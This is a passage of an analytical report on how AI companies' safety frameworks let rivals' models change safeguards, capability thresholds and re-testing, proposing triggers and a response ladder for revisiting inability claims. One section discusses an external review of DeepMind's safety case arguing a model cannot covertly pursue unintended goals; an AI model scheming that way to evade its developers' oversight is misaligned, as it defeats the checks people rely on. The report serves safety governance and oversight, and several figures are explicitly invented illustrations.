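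They also describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have made him ill. Each mine's operator could truthfully say that he would have become ill even without his exposure there. Some courts would hold all five operators liable anyway. A company that protected against a known danger, then stopped because a competitor had no such protection, may be in a weaker legal position than one that never noticed the danger, because it can't say that the harm was unforeseeable.

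Defenders of the marginal approach can also point to its use in biological research. If several laboratories already work with a virus, another one adds relatively little risk, while work on a new pathogen creates a danger that didn't exist before. Williams and colleagues accept the comparison but note that strict regulation of biological laboratories stops the total risk from growing unnoticed.

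Tse and colleagues, who include staff of Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3, propose a practical version of this approach. They would require the most testing and outside review for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier, standard testing for those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below it. This directs limited testing and review effort to the releases that make the most difference. But because the baseline moves, a model that needed full testing last year could pass with lighter measures this year only because closed models had improved. Tse and colleagues recognise the danger of small increases adding up, and advise developers to review periodically whether the threshold for release should change.

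Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models, argues instead that anyone who learns to stop one attack with an open model can help stop millions of others. On this view, a release lowers risk as well as raising it, and a baseline that counts only what attackers gain leaves out what defenders gain. The Next Web quotes a reply from a critic, Papadatos, who considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Who is right probably depends on the type of attack. Defenders may keep up when they only have to install an update, but they won't when they have to replace old medical equipment.

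The critics' proposed limit on total risk doesn't tell an individual company what to do after others have exceeded it. If an open-weight model has already taken the risk past the limit, A can't bring it back down by withholding its own model. It can only avoid adding the 40 people in the earlier example. That is why Alaga and Chen ask developers to prepare to reduce the total before it becomes unacceptable, and to say which baseline they are using. A could state its baselines today by reporting two numbers for each dangerous ability, one against the tools of 2023 and one against the tools available now. If the first number keeps growing while the second stays small, the total risk is rising even though each release looks safe.

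## What company frameworks and the EU code allow when a competitor is ahead

Most large developers have published safety frameworks that cover what they may do when a rival pulls ahead. These frameworks set capability thresholds and list the protections a model needs once it crosses one. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with a framework in October 2025. At least six of them took competitors' models into account: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

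A rival's model can affect a company's rules in three ways:

- A safeguard clause lets the company weaken the protections on a model that has crossed a threshold.
- A threshold clause changes whether the company's model counts as having crossed the threshold at all.
- A re-test clause makes the company examine its own model again.

Only a re-test clause helps to check a company's claim that its model lacks an ability. A safeguard clause has no effect while the company maintains that claim, because the framework requires no extra protections for a model without the ability. A threshold clause can even make the claim easier to defend.

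These documents change often. Google DeepMind published three versions of its framework between May 2024 and September 2025, Anthropic updated its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI announced a rewrite that August. The clauses quoted below from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon date from 2025, so anyone relying on one should check for a newer version.

### Clauses that let a company lower its safeguards

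Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, mentioned competitors only in connection with an extreme emergency. Under the policy, Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions, after consulting governments, if a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help stop it.

The version of October 2024 set a much lower bar, which Anthropic kept in May 2025. Another developer only had to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, since the extra risk it added would be small. In return it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to press the US government to regulate. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for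 Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic also undertook to keep more conservative safeguards than the other developer. (The Forum is an industry body, and its members at the time were the same six companies.)

The words "about to" meant that Anthropic could have acted on a forecast. Forecasts of what other companies' models will do are often wrong, as the jump in hacking ability in April 2026 showed. Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3 in February 2026, so the clause is evidence of what the company considered reasonable in 2025, not of what its current rules permit.

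OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, had no competitor clause. The company added one in April 2025, in version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. It applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that capability, on four conditions:

1. It rigorously confirms that this has happened.
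2. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

This is stricter than Anthropic's 2025 clause, because the rival must already have the model. But the fourth condition is weakest where OpenAI would be most likely to use the clause, which is when the rival's model is open-weight and anyone can strip out its safeguards. Almost any safeguard on a closed model is more protective than that. The second condition is then the main limit, and OpenAI attached no number to "meaningfully". It is also unclear whether companies like Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models by several months on hacking, count as frontier developers.

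OpenAI may not keep this clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 18 August the company was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI still used the existing framework to designate Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) says the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. Unless a newer text replaces them, outsiders can hold OpenAI to the four 2025 conditions.

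Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, did not mention competitors' safeguards. The second, in February 2025, made the company's adoption of its own protocols depend partly on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. The company removed that wording in September 2025 but kept the view that some protections do society much less good unless the whole industry applies them.

It also kept a rule about security levels, which determine how well the company protects a model's weights from theft. In the February version, the company could adjust the level if its model was not meaningfully different in capability from widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In the September version, it can do so if its model is similar in capability to publicly available models with weaker security, whether or not those models have caused harm.

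### Clauses that change what counts as crossing a threshold

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two decisions. A company first decides whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm and, if it does, whether the safeguards are good enough to release it. Safeguard clauses apply to the second decision, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon let other companies' models influence the first.

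Meta's February 2025 framework is the clearest case. It classifies a model as Critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" the harm, meaning the harm would not occur without it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the comparison includes other frontier models. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

Microsoft, also in February 2025, committed to considering how much a model adds to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models. Microsoft uses this comparison to help decide whether the model has a dangerous capability and at what level. Amazon asks whether a model gives material help "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". This wording could include or exclude other companies' models.

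OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets its own thresholds and explains how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May and said the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. The governance framework has no clause for lowering safeguards because of a rival. It defines three tiers each for hacking, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation. The baseline varies by tier. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches Tier 2 if it gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons compared with the tools available in 2021, so a competitor's release can't change that threshold. In hacking, Tier 1 includes help "equivalent to publicly available resources", which grow each time someone releases a stronger open-weight model.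 Tier 3 describes what the model can do by itself and makes no comparison.

A hypothetical case shows how much the rules differ. Suppose a new model gives novices substantial help in making a known pathogen, far more than search engines did, but no more than a model anyone can already download.

| Rule | What the company compares the model with | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's governance framework, Tier 2 | Tools available in 2021 | Crosses |
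| Anthropic's 2025 policy, first assessment | The world of 2023 | Crosses |
| Microsoft | Current tools, including open-weight models | Could stay below |
| Meta, Critical level | Whether the harm would occur without this model | Stays below |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | Depends on whether AI models count as tools |

A reader who saw only the companies' conclusions might think that the models differed.

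The use of a threshold clause is also harder for outsiders to notice than the use of a safeguard clause. A company must accept that its model is dangerous before it lowers its safeguards. If the baseline has risen, however, the company can report that the model is below the threshold, as it would if the model were weak. A reviewer needs the test results and the baseline, as well as the conclusion, to tell whether the model is weak or the baseline has risen.

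One company's threshold clause can also give another company grounds to use its safeguard clause. Williams and colleagues point out that Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release models below Critical, which may lead it to release them with fewer protections. A competitor with a safeguard clause could then cite Meta's release as a reason to reduce its own protections.

### Clauses that prompt a new look at one's own model

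Williams and colleagues reproduce clauses from six companies' frameworks, and none of these clauses requires a company to re-test its own model because a rival's model has shown a dangerous ability. However, they chose the clauses to show how companies treat marginal risk, so the selection can't show how common re-testing requirements are across the full frameworks.

OpenAI's governance framework comes close to covering a competitor's results. It lists "insights from other deployed models" among the sources for assessing risk, and OpenAI may run lighter tests when it has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. But its examples of such reasons are further training, new uses of the model and serious incidents, all of which concern OpenAI's own model. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also commits the company to reassessing its safeguards if new evidence emerges,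 which could cover a competitor's result but doesn't mention one.

For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report it writes for the EU, and considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. A rival model's success at a task can cast doubt on the claim that OpenAI's model can't do it, but it doesn't change what OpenAI's model can do. A safety team could therefore follow the rule correctly and leave the doubtful claim in place.

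Another rule in the same document could close the gap. OpenAI commits to reassessing a model and updating its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". A similar model succeeding where OpenAI's failed could count as such grounds. But someone at OpenAI would have to make that case, and the company's fixed schedule doesn't assign anyone to do so.

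The EU code comes closer to requiring an automatic re-test. It lets a company skip some tests if its model resembles a safe reference model. If the reference model loses that status, the company must find another or run the tests it skipped. A rival's result could cause this, but only for companies that used the exemption.

### Security and safety under the EU code

The code separates security measures (Commitment 6), which protect a model against theft and unauthorised access, from safety measures (Commitment 5), such as filters and training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Williams and colleagues think Commitment 6 appears to let a company judge its security needs relative to open models. They find it less clear whether a company may do the same for safety measures, and add that the AI Act leaves open whether companies may measure risk against competitors.

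It makes sense to treat security differently because a thief who steals a company's weights gains little if equally capable weights are free to download. That reasoning does not extend to a closed rival with poor security, because a thief would still have to steal its weights. Google DeepMind's phrase "publicly available models" could cover a closed model sold to the public, so it looks broader than the code's wording.

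Even for security, a comparison with a rival model has to cover every dangerous ability, because a thief gets the whole model. GLM-5.3 wrote exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, but that alone wouldn't justify protecting its weights less carefully if Mythos Preview is much better at biology.

The argument is weaker for safety measures. It holds only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it and gain nothing from using both, and Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions are met. Until the Commission or a court decides, companies could reasonably read the code either way on whether they may remove their filters because an open-weight model has none.

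The code also requires a safety margin when companies decide whether a risk is acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says this margin should cover improvements after the assessment, under-elicitation and attackers getting round the protections, and reports that companies often leave the margin out. A rival's unexpected success is evidence about how much margin to allow for under-elicitation, so under the code it could be a reason to raise protections even where another clause would let the company lower them.

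### What outsiders would learn if a company used its clause

Outsiders would have difficulty establishing whether any developer has already used a competitor clause, because the companies promised very different amounts of disclosure.

| Company | What a rival's model can change | Disclosure promised in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 policy, since replaced) | Required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, and make the case for US regulation |
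| OpenAI (Preparedness Framework, 2025) | Required safeguards | Announce the adjustment, and share information showing that its safeguards remain stronger |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Security level | None |
| Meta (2025) | Whether the model is Critical | None |
| Microsoft (2025) | Whether the model has a dangerous capability, and at what level | None |
| Amazon (2025) | Possibly, whether the model crosses the threshold | None |

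"None" refers only to the passages that Williams and colleagues quote, and a company may have promised elsewhere, in more general terms, to publish its assessments. Still, if OpenAI has announced no adjustment, that is some evidence that it hasn't made one, whereas the lack of an announcement from Meta or Microsoft would be almost no evidence. Even Anthropic promised only to acknowledge the level of risk, which it could have done without saying exactly which safeguards it had lowered.

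Apart from the planned rewrite, the steps OpenAI disclosed in the second half of 2026 were toward more caution. Every other change Axios listed in August added protection, such as stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards during training. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks. In November, it confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra until it could meet its own safety standards.

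OpenAI was ahead on hacking, so this doesn't show how it would behave under pressure from a rival. The clause is more relevant to High than to Critical. OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 High in cybersecurity in July, and GLM-5.3, released later that summer, can string together several stages of an attack and has safeguards that anyone can remove. If GLM-5.3 also meets OpenAI's definition of High, the clause's first requirement may already be met at that level. OpenAI would still have to show that weaker safeguards on its own High models would not meaningfully increase the risk.

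### The companies' reasons and the objections to them

Only Anthropic and OpenAI explained their safeguard clauses in any detail. Anthropic said in 2025 that its own contribution to the risk would be small. OpenAI says that a reckless competitor limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. Google DeepMind says that some protections work only if everyone adopts them. That describes the problem fairly, but it gives no company a reason to go first. If every developer waits for the others, none adopts the protection, and each can say that adopting it alone would have achieved little.

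The Frontier Model Forum argues that a company measuring risk against a fixed date, such as 2023, could put itself at a competitive disadvantage while others proceed with weaker safeguards. The company might be unable to keep to that standard without industry-wide or international rules. Using a fixed date also leaves out changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. The Forum acknowledges that a moving baseline lets small increases in risk build up, which it calls "risk creep".

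It suggests a compromise in which developers commit to standards at least as stringent as the current industry baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards, publicly or privately, to make that possible. This would stop a company from falling behind the others, but the required standard would drop if the industry's baseline did. The commitment is also less demanding than OpenAI's fourth condition, which requires the company to stay ahead of the careless developer. Private sharing might help companies compare safeguards without showing attackers how to beat them, but outsiders couldn't check the comparison.

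Williams and colleagues object that companies can't make the comparison reliably. They note that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stronger protections, known as ASL-3, without having determined whether the model needed them. A developer that can't settle that question about its own model will struggle to "rigorously confirm" the answer for another company's.

When a company can't rule out that its own model has crossed a threshold, the cautious choice is to assume that it has, as OpenAI has done according to its governance framework. Under a safeguard clause, making the same assumption about a rival's model would let the company weaken its own protections, so the evidence about a rival has to be stronger. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is consistent with this, but Anthropic's 2025 wording was not, because it allowed for a rival that was merely on track to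 cross a threshold.

Williams and colleagues also note that none of the frameworks mentions competitive disadvantage as a reason, although stricter protections take time and money. They think a good safety record can also be an advantage, because it attracts customers and staff and prepares a company for regulation. If lost sales are part of the motive, a company should say so, so that readers know to look harder at its estimate of the rival's safeguards.

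*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* focuses more on inconsistency between companies than on any one clause. With no shared baseline, some developers treat thresholds as tripwires that stop a release, while others treat them as steps that each require more protection. The paper argues that this makes it hard for regulators and users to understand companies' choices, and that comparing models with competitors' can create a false sense of safety. AI companies each set their own limit on acceptable risk, and some allow it to change based on what competitors do, whereas in American aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for every airline.

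OpenAI's leaders now seem to want something closer to the aviation model. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a post by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, which proposes that all developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. Under a common standard, careful companies would no longer lose out to careless ones, which would remove much of the reason for a safeguard clause. Altman and Brockman acknowledge that OpenAI's own pause in September hurt it competitively.

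The proposal depends on a common measure of capability, and OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Because perplexity measures general ability, a model such as Kimi K3, which nearly matched the leaders on general benchmarks but fell far behind them on exploits, could reach a shared threshold without having the dangerous skill. A model trained specifically for hacking could have the skill while still below the threshold. Shared thresholds would also do little about developers who decline to take part, and one of them could still release the open-weight model that triggers everyone else's clauses.

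## Setting triggers for rival releases and acting on them

The competitor clauses that Williams and colleagues collected don't require a re-test after a rival's success, so a safety team has to write that requirement into its own safety case by setting triggers. A trigger is an observation, fixed in advance, that obliges the developer to re-examine a claim. If a team waits until bad news arrives to decide what counts, it can usually find a reason to dismiss the news.

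### Keeping a safety case current

A dynamic safety case is a safety case that engineers keep revising while the system is in use. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) credits the idea to Denney and colleagues, who wanted engineers to keep recalculating their confidence in a system during its working life. Cârlan and colleagues applied the idea to frontier AI in 2024.

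The developer lists the assumptions behind its claim and gives each one an indicator, a measurement that would change if the assumption stopped being true. It then sets a limit for each indicator and writes down what it will do if the indicator passes it. Suppose company A assumes that new prompts and tools will add no more than nine points to its model's hacking score within a year. The indicator is the gain that new methods have produced on similar models, the limit is nine points, and the response is to rerun the test with those methods.

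Developers already use some limits on how long a safety assessment stays valid, but most of them depend on changes to the developer's own model or on the calendar. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case expires after further training that uses roughly 10% as much compute as the original pre-training. Tse and colleagues advise developers of open-weight models to re-test after a material change in training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. Google DeepMind relies on regular test dates. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next test will too.

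*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises that assumption. In the safety case, DeepMind argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The reviewers note that some of the abilities involved, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful, so the company is working to improve them. They want DeepMind to state in the safety case which observed behaviour would invalidate it. DeepMind could also include a rival's success there.

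*CUBICS* (2026) notes that monitoring systems in other industries often report only whether a system has broken a limit. Company A should also record how much the news changed the probability that its claim is wrong, because a rise from 4% to 10% and a rise from 4% to 60% could set off the same trigger but call for different amounts of work.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that live data can overwhelm a dynamic safety case and that indicators have no common standards. Data volume is a smaller problem when tracking rival releases, because a person can follow the few relevant models that come out each month. The lack of standards matters more, since two companies could set very different limits and both truthfully report that no trigger had gone off.

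### Four indicators

The limits in this table are illustrative, and each company would need to set its own.

| Indicator | Data source | Limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Peer crossing:** a model of equal or lower general ability reaches the capability threshold | Independent test results, developers' system cards and a general capability index | One credible result at or above the pass mark, or a developer's statement that it can't rule out a crossing | Models that nobody has tested look the same as models that failed |
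| **Excess shortfall:** A's model scores too far below the prediction from its comparators | A's own score and the comparators' scores on the same test | Two standard errors of the prediction, converted to points on the day A makes the claim | With few comparators, the limit is so wide that it misses moderate problems |
| **Elicitation gain:** a new method raises the scores of similar models | Leaderboards, code repositories, preprints and A's own trials on open-weight models | Total gains since A's last full test exceed half the distance from A's best score to the pass mark | Attackers and companies may keep their best methods private |
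| **Open-weight crossing:** a model that anyone can download reaches the threshold | Independent tests of versions with the safeguards removed | The first such model, whatever its general ability | Someone may fine-tune a model past the threshold without announcing it |

For peer crossings, company A should allow for error in the general index. If index values are uncertain by about three points, a rival up to three points above A's model counts as a peer. In the worked example, A's model had an index of 155, so a rival at 149 that crossed the pass mark would set off the trigger, but one at 161 would not. Stronger models that cross are still worth recording, because they move the fitted line and may set off the shortfall trigger later.

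The shortfall limit needs to be a fixed number of points because a surprising rival makes predictions less certain. With the original seven comparators, two standard errors came to about 19 points, and chance alone would produce a larger shortfall about 5% of the time. When the rival at index 149 scored 67, two standard errors grew to about 30 points. A limit recalculated each time would therefore have loosened just as the reasons for doubt grew. Keeping it at 19 points avoids this but produces more false alarms when scores are scattered. In the index-149 case, A's shortfall was 14 points, so only the peer-crossing trigger would have gone off.

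Elicitation gains need a running total because several small improvements can together exceed a limit that none exceeds alone. A's best score was 42 after fine-tuning, 18 points below the pass mark, so the limit in the table would be nine points. If a new scaffold adds five points to similar models and a better way of managing long tasks adds another five, the total exceeds the limit and A should test its model with both. The gains may overlap, so a test is more reliable than adding 10 to A's score.

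An open-weight crossing mainly affects how much A's claim matters. If the open-weight model is no more capable in general than A's, the crossing is also evidence about A's own model and sets off the peer-crossing trigger too. A should record the two findings separately and give them to different people, because the person who decides that A's claim matters less shouldn't also decide whether to check it.

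### The response ladder

When a trigger goes off, the team needs to know what to do next, who must do it and by when. No standard deadlines exist, but a company could use steps and deadlines like those below. The first three deadlines run from the day the rival's result appears, because counting from the day someone notices it would give the team a reason not to look.

| Step | What justifies it | Owner | Deadline |
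|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the report | Any trigger | Head of evaluations | 3 working days |
| 2. Rerun the rival's set-up on A's model | The result holds up, or the check can't settle the matter in time | Lead engineer for that dangerous skill | 2 weeks |
| 3. Repeat full elicitation | The score rises by more than it normally varies between runs, the shortfall passes its limit, or A can't copy the set-up | A team that did not run the original tests | 6 weeks |
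| 4. Protect the model as if it had crossed the threshold | The chance that it has the ability is still too high when a deadline passes | Executive responsible for the safety framework | 2 working days after that deadline |
| 5. Withdraw or reword the claim | The model reaches the pass mark, or the evidence no longer covers the wording | Author of the safety case, with that executive's signature | 5 working days after the finding |

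Checking the report comes first because it takes little effort and many reports are misleading. If the head of evaluations concludes that a result isn't relevant to A's claim, the safety case should include that conclusion and the reason for it, so that a later reviewer can see whether the same excuse keeps recurring.

Access to the test often determines whether A can finish the second step in two weeks. Running a model through a simulated network such as AISI's Zero Energy takes few resources, but A can't build one in that time. If the tester won't share such an environment, A can ask the tester to run A's model in it. If neither is possible by the deadline, A should go on to the third step. Otherwise, a rival could prevent a re-test by keeping its methods secret.

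Full elicitation takes longest because it includes fine-tuning and new tools. Its six-week deadline is already about a third of the shortest recent lag between closed and open-weight models on hacking, which was four months. The deadline can't be much longer if A's protections are supposed to give defenders time.

A doesn't need to finish these tests before adding protections. It should compare the cost of the protections with the harm they would prevent if the model did have the ability. If they cost $5 million a year and would prevent $500 million of expected harm, they are worth having when the chance that the model has the ability is above 1%. In the worked example the chance was still about 2.4% after every test, so A should add them. If an open-weight model then removed 60% of the benefit, as in the earlier example of 100 attackers, the protections would prevent $200 million of harm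 and the threshold would rise to 2.5%, making the decision almost even. These numbers are invented, and real estimates of harm are much rougher, but the calculation shows how marginal risk affects whether A should protect the model. Marginal risk should have no effect on whether A re-tests the model or corrects its claim.

A company can appropriately reword its claim when the evidence still supports a narrower one. If A's model can take over a network from the inside but has failed every attempt to get in from outside, A can limit its claim to attacks from outside. It should publish the old wording next to the new and name a result that would refute the new claim. Otherwise a company could keep narrowing its claim whenever evidence contradicted it and never admit that one was false.

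Withdrawing a claim is also different from withdrawing a model, and Goemans and colleagues' template calls for both a revision protocol for updating the safety case and an emergency protocol for taking the system offline quickly. They list two defeaters for the emergency protocol: harm may spread faster than the developer can respond, and developers have strong commercial reasons not to shut down a model. The second is a good reason not to put the head of sales or product in charge of the last two steps.

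A developer that has published its model's weights can't take the last two steps in the same way. It can correct its claim, but it can't add protections to copies that other people hold. Tse and colleagues say that if someone finds an open-weight model unacceptably dangerous after release, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem, such as the sites that host it. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore needs to apply its triggers before release. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 allowed for this, since vetted security partners tested the model in controlled settings before the company published the weights.

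### Two companies that acted on doubt

Companies have already taken the fourth step without proof that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so for ChatGPT agent two months later. Both decisions concerned the models' potential to help with biological weapons.

Anthropic began preparing before it had a model that seemed to need the protections. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was far enough below the threshold but had improved on some related tasks. Anthropic therefore decided to protect its next, most advanced model whether or not testing showed a need, partly to be ready and partly to learn how the protections worked in practice.

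The tests of Opus 4 were ambiguous. In one, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources averaged 25%, and those who also had Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk. The result was in the acceptable range, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. But each average was uncertain by 13 points, and the uplift would have passed 2.8 if the group without the model had scored three points lower. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to that threshold to rule out the need for protection.

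Other results supported the same conclusion. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, above the 0.80 that Anthropic would count as evidence that a model had crossed the threshold. It scored 0.72 on another, in the range that called for more evaluation. Experts from Deloitte found substantially higher risk in parts of the process but also errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Anthropic's process is a useful example of how to assign owners. Its Frontier Red Team wrote the capability report, a separate team called Alignment Stress Testing criticised it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive made the decision. Anthropic called the decision provisional and said it might return to lighter protections if further testing showed the model didn't need the stronger ones.

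Other models played a small part in this decision. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Those models may well have included rivals' models, but the testers reported that Opus 4 was ahead. Anthropic's other main comparison was with its own Sonnet 3.7.

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI treated a launch as High in biology and chemistry for the first time, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. The product, ChatGPT agent, could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High. It said it acted anyway because earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and a series of improvements that each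 looked minor could together take a model across the threshold.

That reasoning answers the objection that small steps add up unnoticed. OpenAI needed it because none of the test results alone would have shown that the model was High. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong. It was the best of the tested models at finding errors in laboratory protocols, but scored below the median expert's 42%. SecureBio gave it ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough literature search, and it answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven experts who each spent three to five hours with the model thought it could considerably help graduate students, but they also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back months.

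OpenAI's stated reasons concerned its own models, and rival models came up only in the testing. SecureBio used control questions that o3 and other leading models always answered correctly, and the seven experts compared the agent with other models and resources they knew. OpenAI didn't cite Anthropic's decision eight weeks earlier, so it is unclear whether that decision had any influence. OpenAI later took the same precaution with the reasoning version of GPT-5, again without definitive evidence.

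The two decisions are therefore precedents for protecting a model when it is unclear whether it has crossed the threshold, but not for doing so because of a rival. Neither company said in 2025 that its model had crossed the threshold, so neither announcement would have set off a peer-crossing trigger that required a confirmed crossing. Yet a third company with a model about as capable as Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent would have had good reason to re-test it, so the limit in the table includes a developer's statement that it can't rule out a crossing.

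### The cost of false alarms

A false alarm occurs when a trigger goes off even though A's model lacks the ability. Suppose eight relevant models come out each quarter, and each has an independent 5% chance of causing a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter is then 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Over a year with 32 releases, the chance is about 81%, and the expected number of false alarms is 1.6.

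The 5% has to cover all the indicators together. If each of the four had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a quarter would also be 81%. In practice false alarms will cluster, because one misleading benchmark can affect several models and indicators at once. The chance of at least one would be lower, but a bad quarter could bring several.

The ladder keeps most false alarms cheap. The following figures are invented:

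1. Checking a report takes 3 person-days, a rerun takes 20 and full elicitation takes 120.
2. Of the false alarms, 40% reach the rerun and 10% reach full elicitation.
3. The average false alarm then costs 3 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × 120 = 23 person-days.
4. With 1.6 a year, the total is about 37 person-days.

For comparison, the outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months.

Company A could reduce false alarms by setting stricter limits, but it would miss more real cases. Suppose that limits with a 5% false-alarm rate catch 70% of false inability claims, and limits with a 1% rate catch 40%. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance in a given year that A's claim is false and that some rival's release could reveal it. The stricter limits would save about 29 person-days a year but add three percentage points to the chance that a false claim stays in place. They are worthwhile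 only if the harm from leaving a false claim in place is equivalent to less than about 1,000 person-days, or four to five years of one person's work. A single serious attack on a hospital network would do far more harm than that, though the comparison should count only the harm that A's protections would have prevented.

This calculation leaves out the effect of repeated false alarms on the team that handles them. On the same figures, only about one alarm in 24 would be real. After a dozen harmless reports, the team may check the next one carelessly, and the 70% would no longer hold. Occasional drills on models with known hidden abilities would help.

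False alarms that reach the fourth step also inconvenience customers. Anthropic's protections for Opus 4 included classifiers, which are separate models that monitor requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous material. Anthropic acknowledged that they would sometimes block legitimate requests and would need extra computing power, and it set up exemptions for vetted users. A company will be much more willing to act on a 2% chance if it has already built such a system and can switch it on for a few weeks while it finishes testing.

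### What outsiders can set in motion

People outside company A can follow three of the four indicators without access to its model, because peer crossings, elicitation gains and open-weight crossings come from public results. They can calculate the fourth, the shortfall, only if A has published its score on a test that others have run under similar conditions. They can also produce evidence by trying a new scaffold on open-weight models and publishing the gains.

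Once a limit has been passed, an outsider can write to the company and cite its own rules. For OpenAI, the strongest basis is the "materially undermined" rule in its governance framework. The letter should name the claim, the rival result and the test that would settle the matter. Even if the company ignores the letter, it will find it harder to say later that nobody warned it.

Outsiders can also find faults in a safety case's argument. The six reviewers of DeepMind's safety case each worked about one day a week for three months, mostly from public documents and with little contact with the company. One premise was that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to cause it. The reviewers' counterexample was the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone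 having to hide anything. They also found that the case never defined "severe harm", and that DeepMind hadn't made clear whether the case had informed its decision to deploy the model.

Their recommendations, adapted to a rival's release, suggest what a reviewer should ask company A for:

1. The exact claim, with the version of the model and the tools it covers, and the decision it supported.
2. How long the claim is supposed to last, and which observations would end it sooner.
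3. The score, the pass mark and the reason for choosing that pass mark.
4. The elicitation record, including prompts, tools, token budget, number of attempts and fine-tuning, with a sample of transcripts.
5. The scores of rival and open-weight models on the same test with the same set-up.
6. The date on which A considered the rival's result, the step of the ladder it reached and the person who decided to stop there.

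A may have good reasons to keep some of this private, especially in biology. Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results for weapons tests, but shares the full assessment with its outside red-teamers and pre-deployment testers. A reviewer who can't see A's scores can ask for an outside tester who has seen them to confirm publicly that A re-examined the claim after the rival's release, and to say whether the tester agreed with the outcome.
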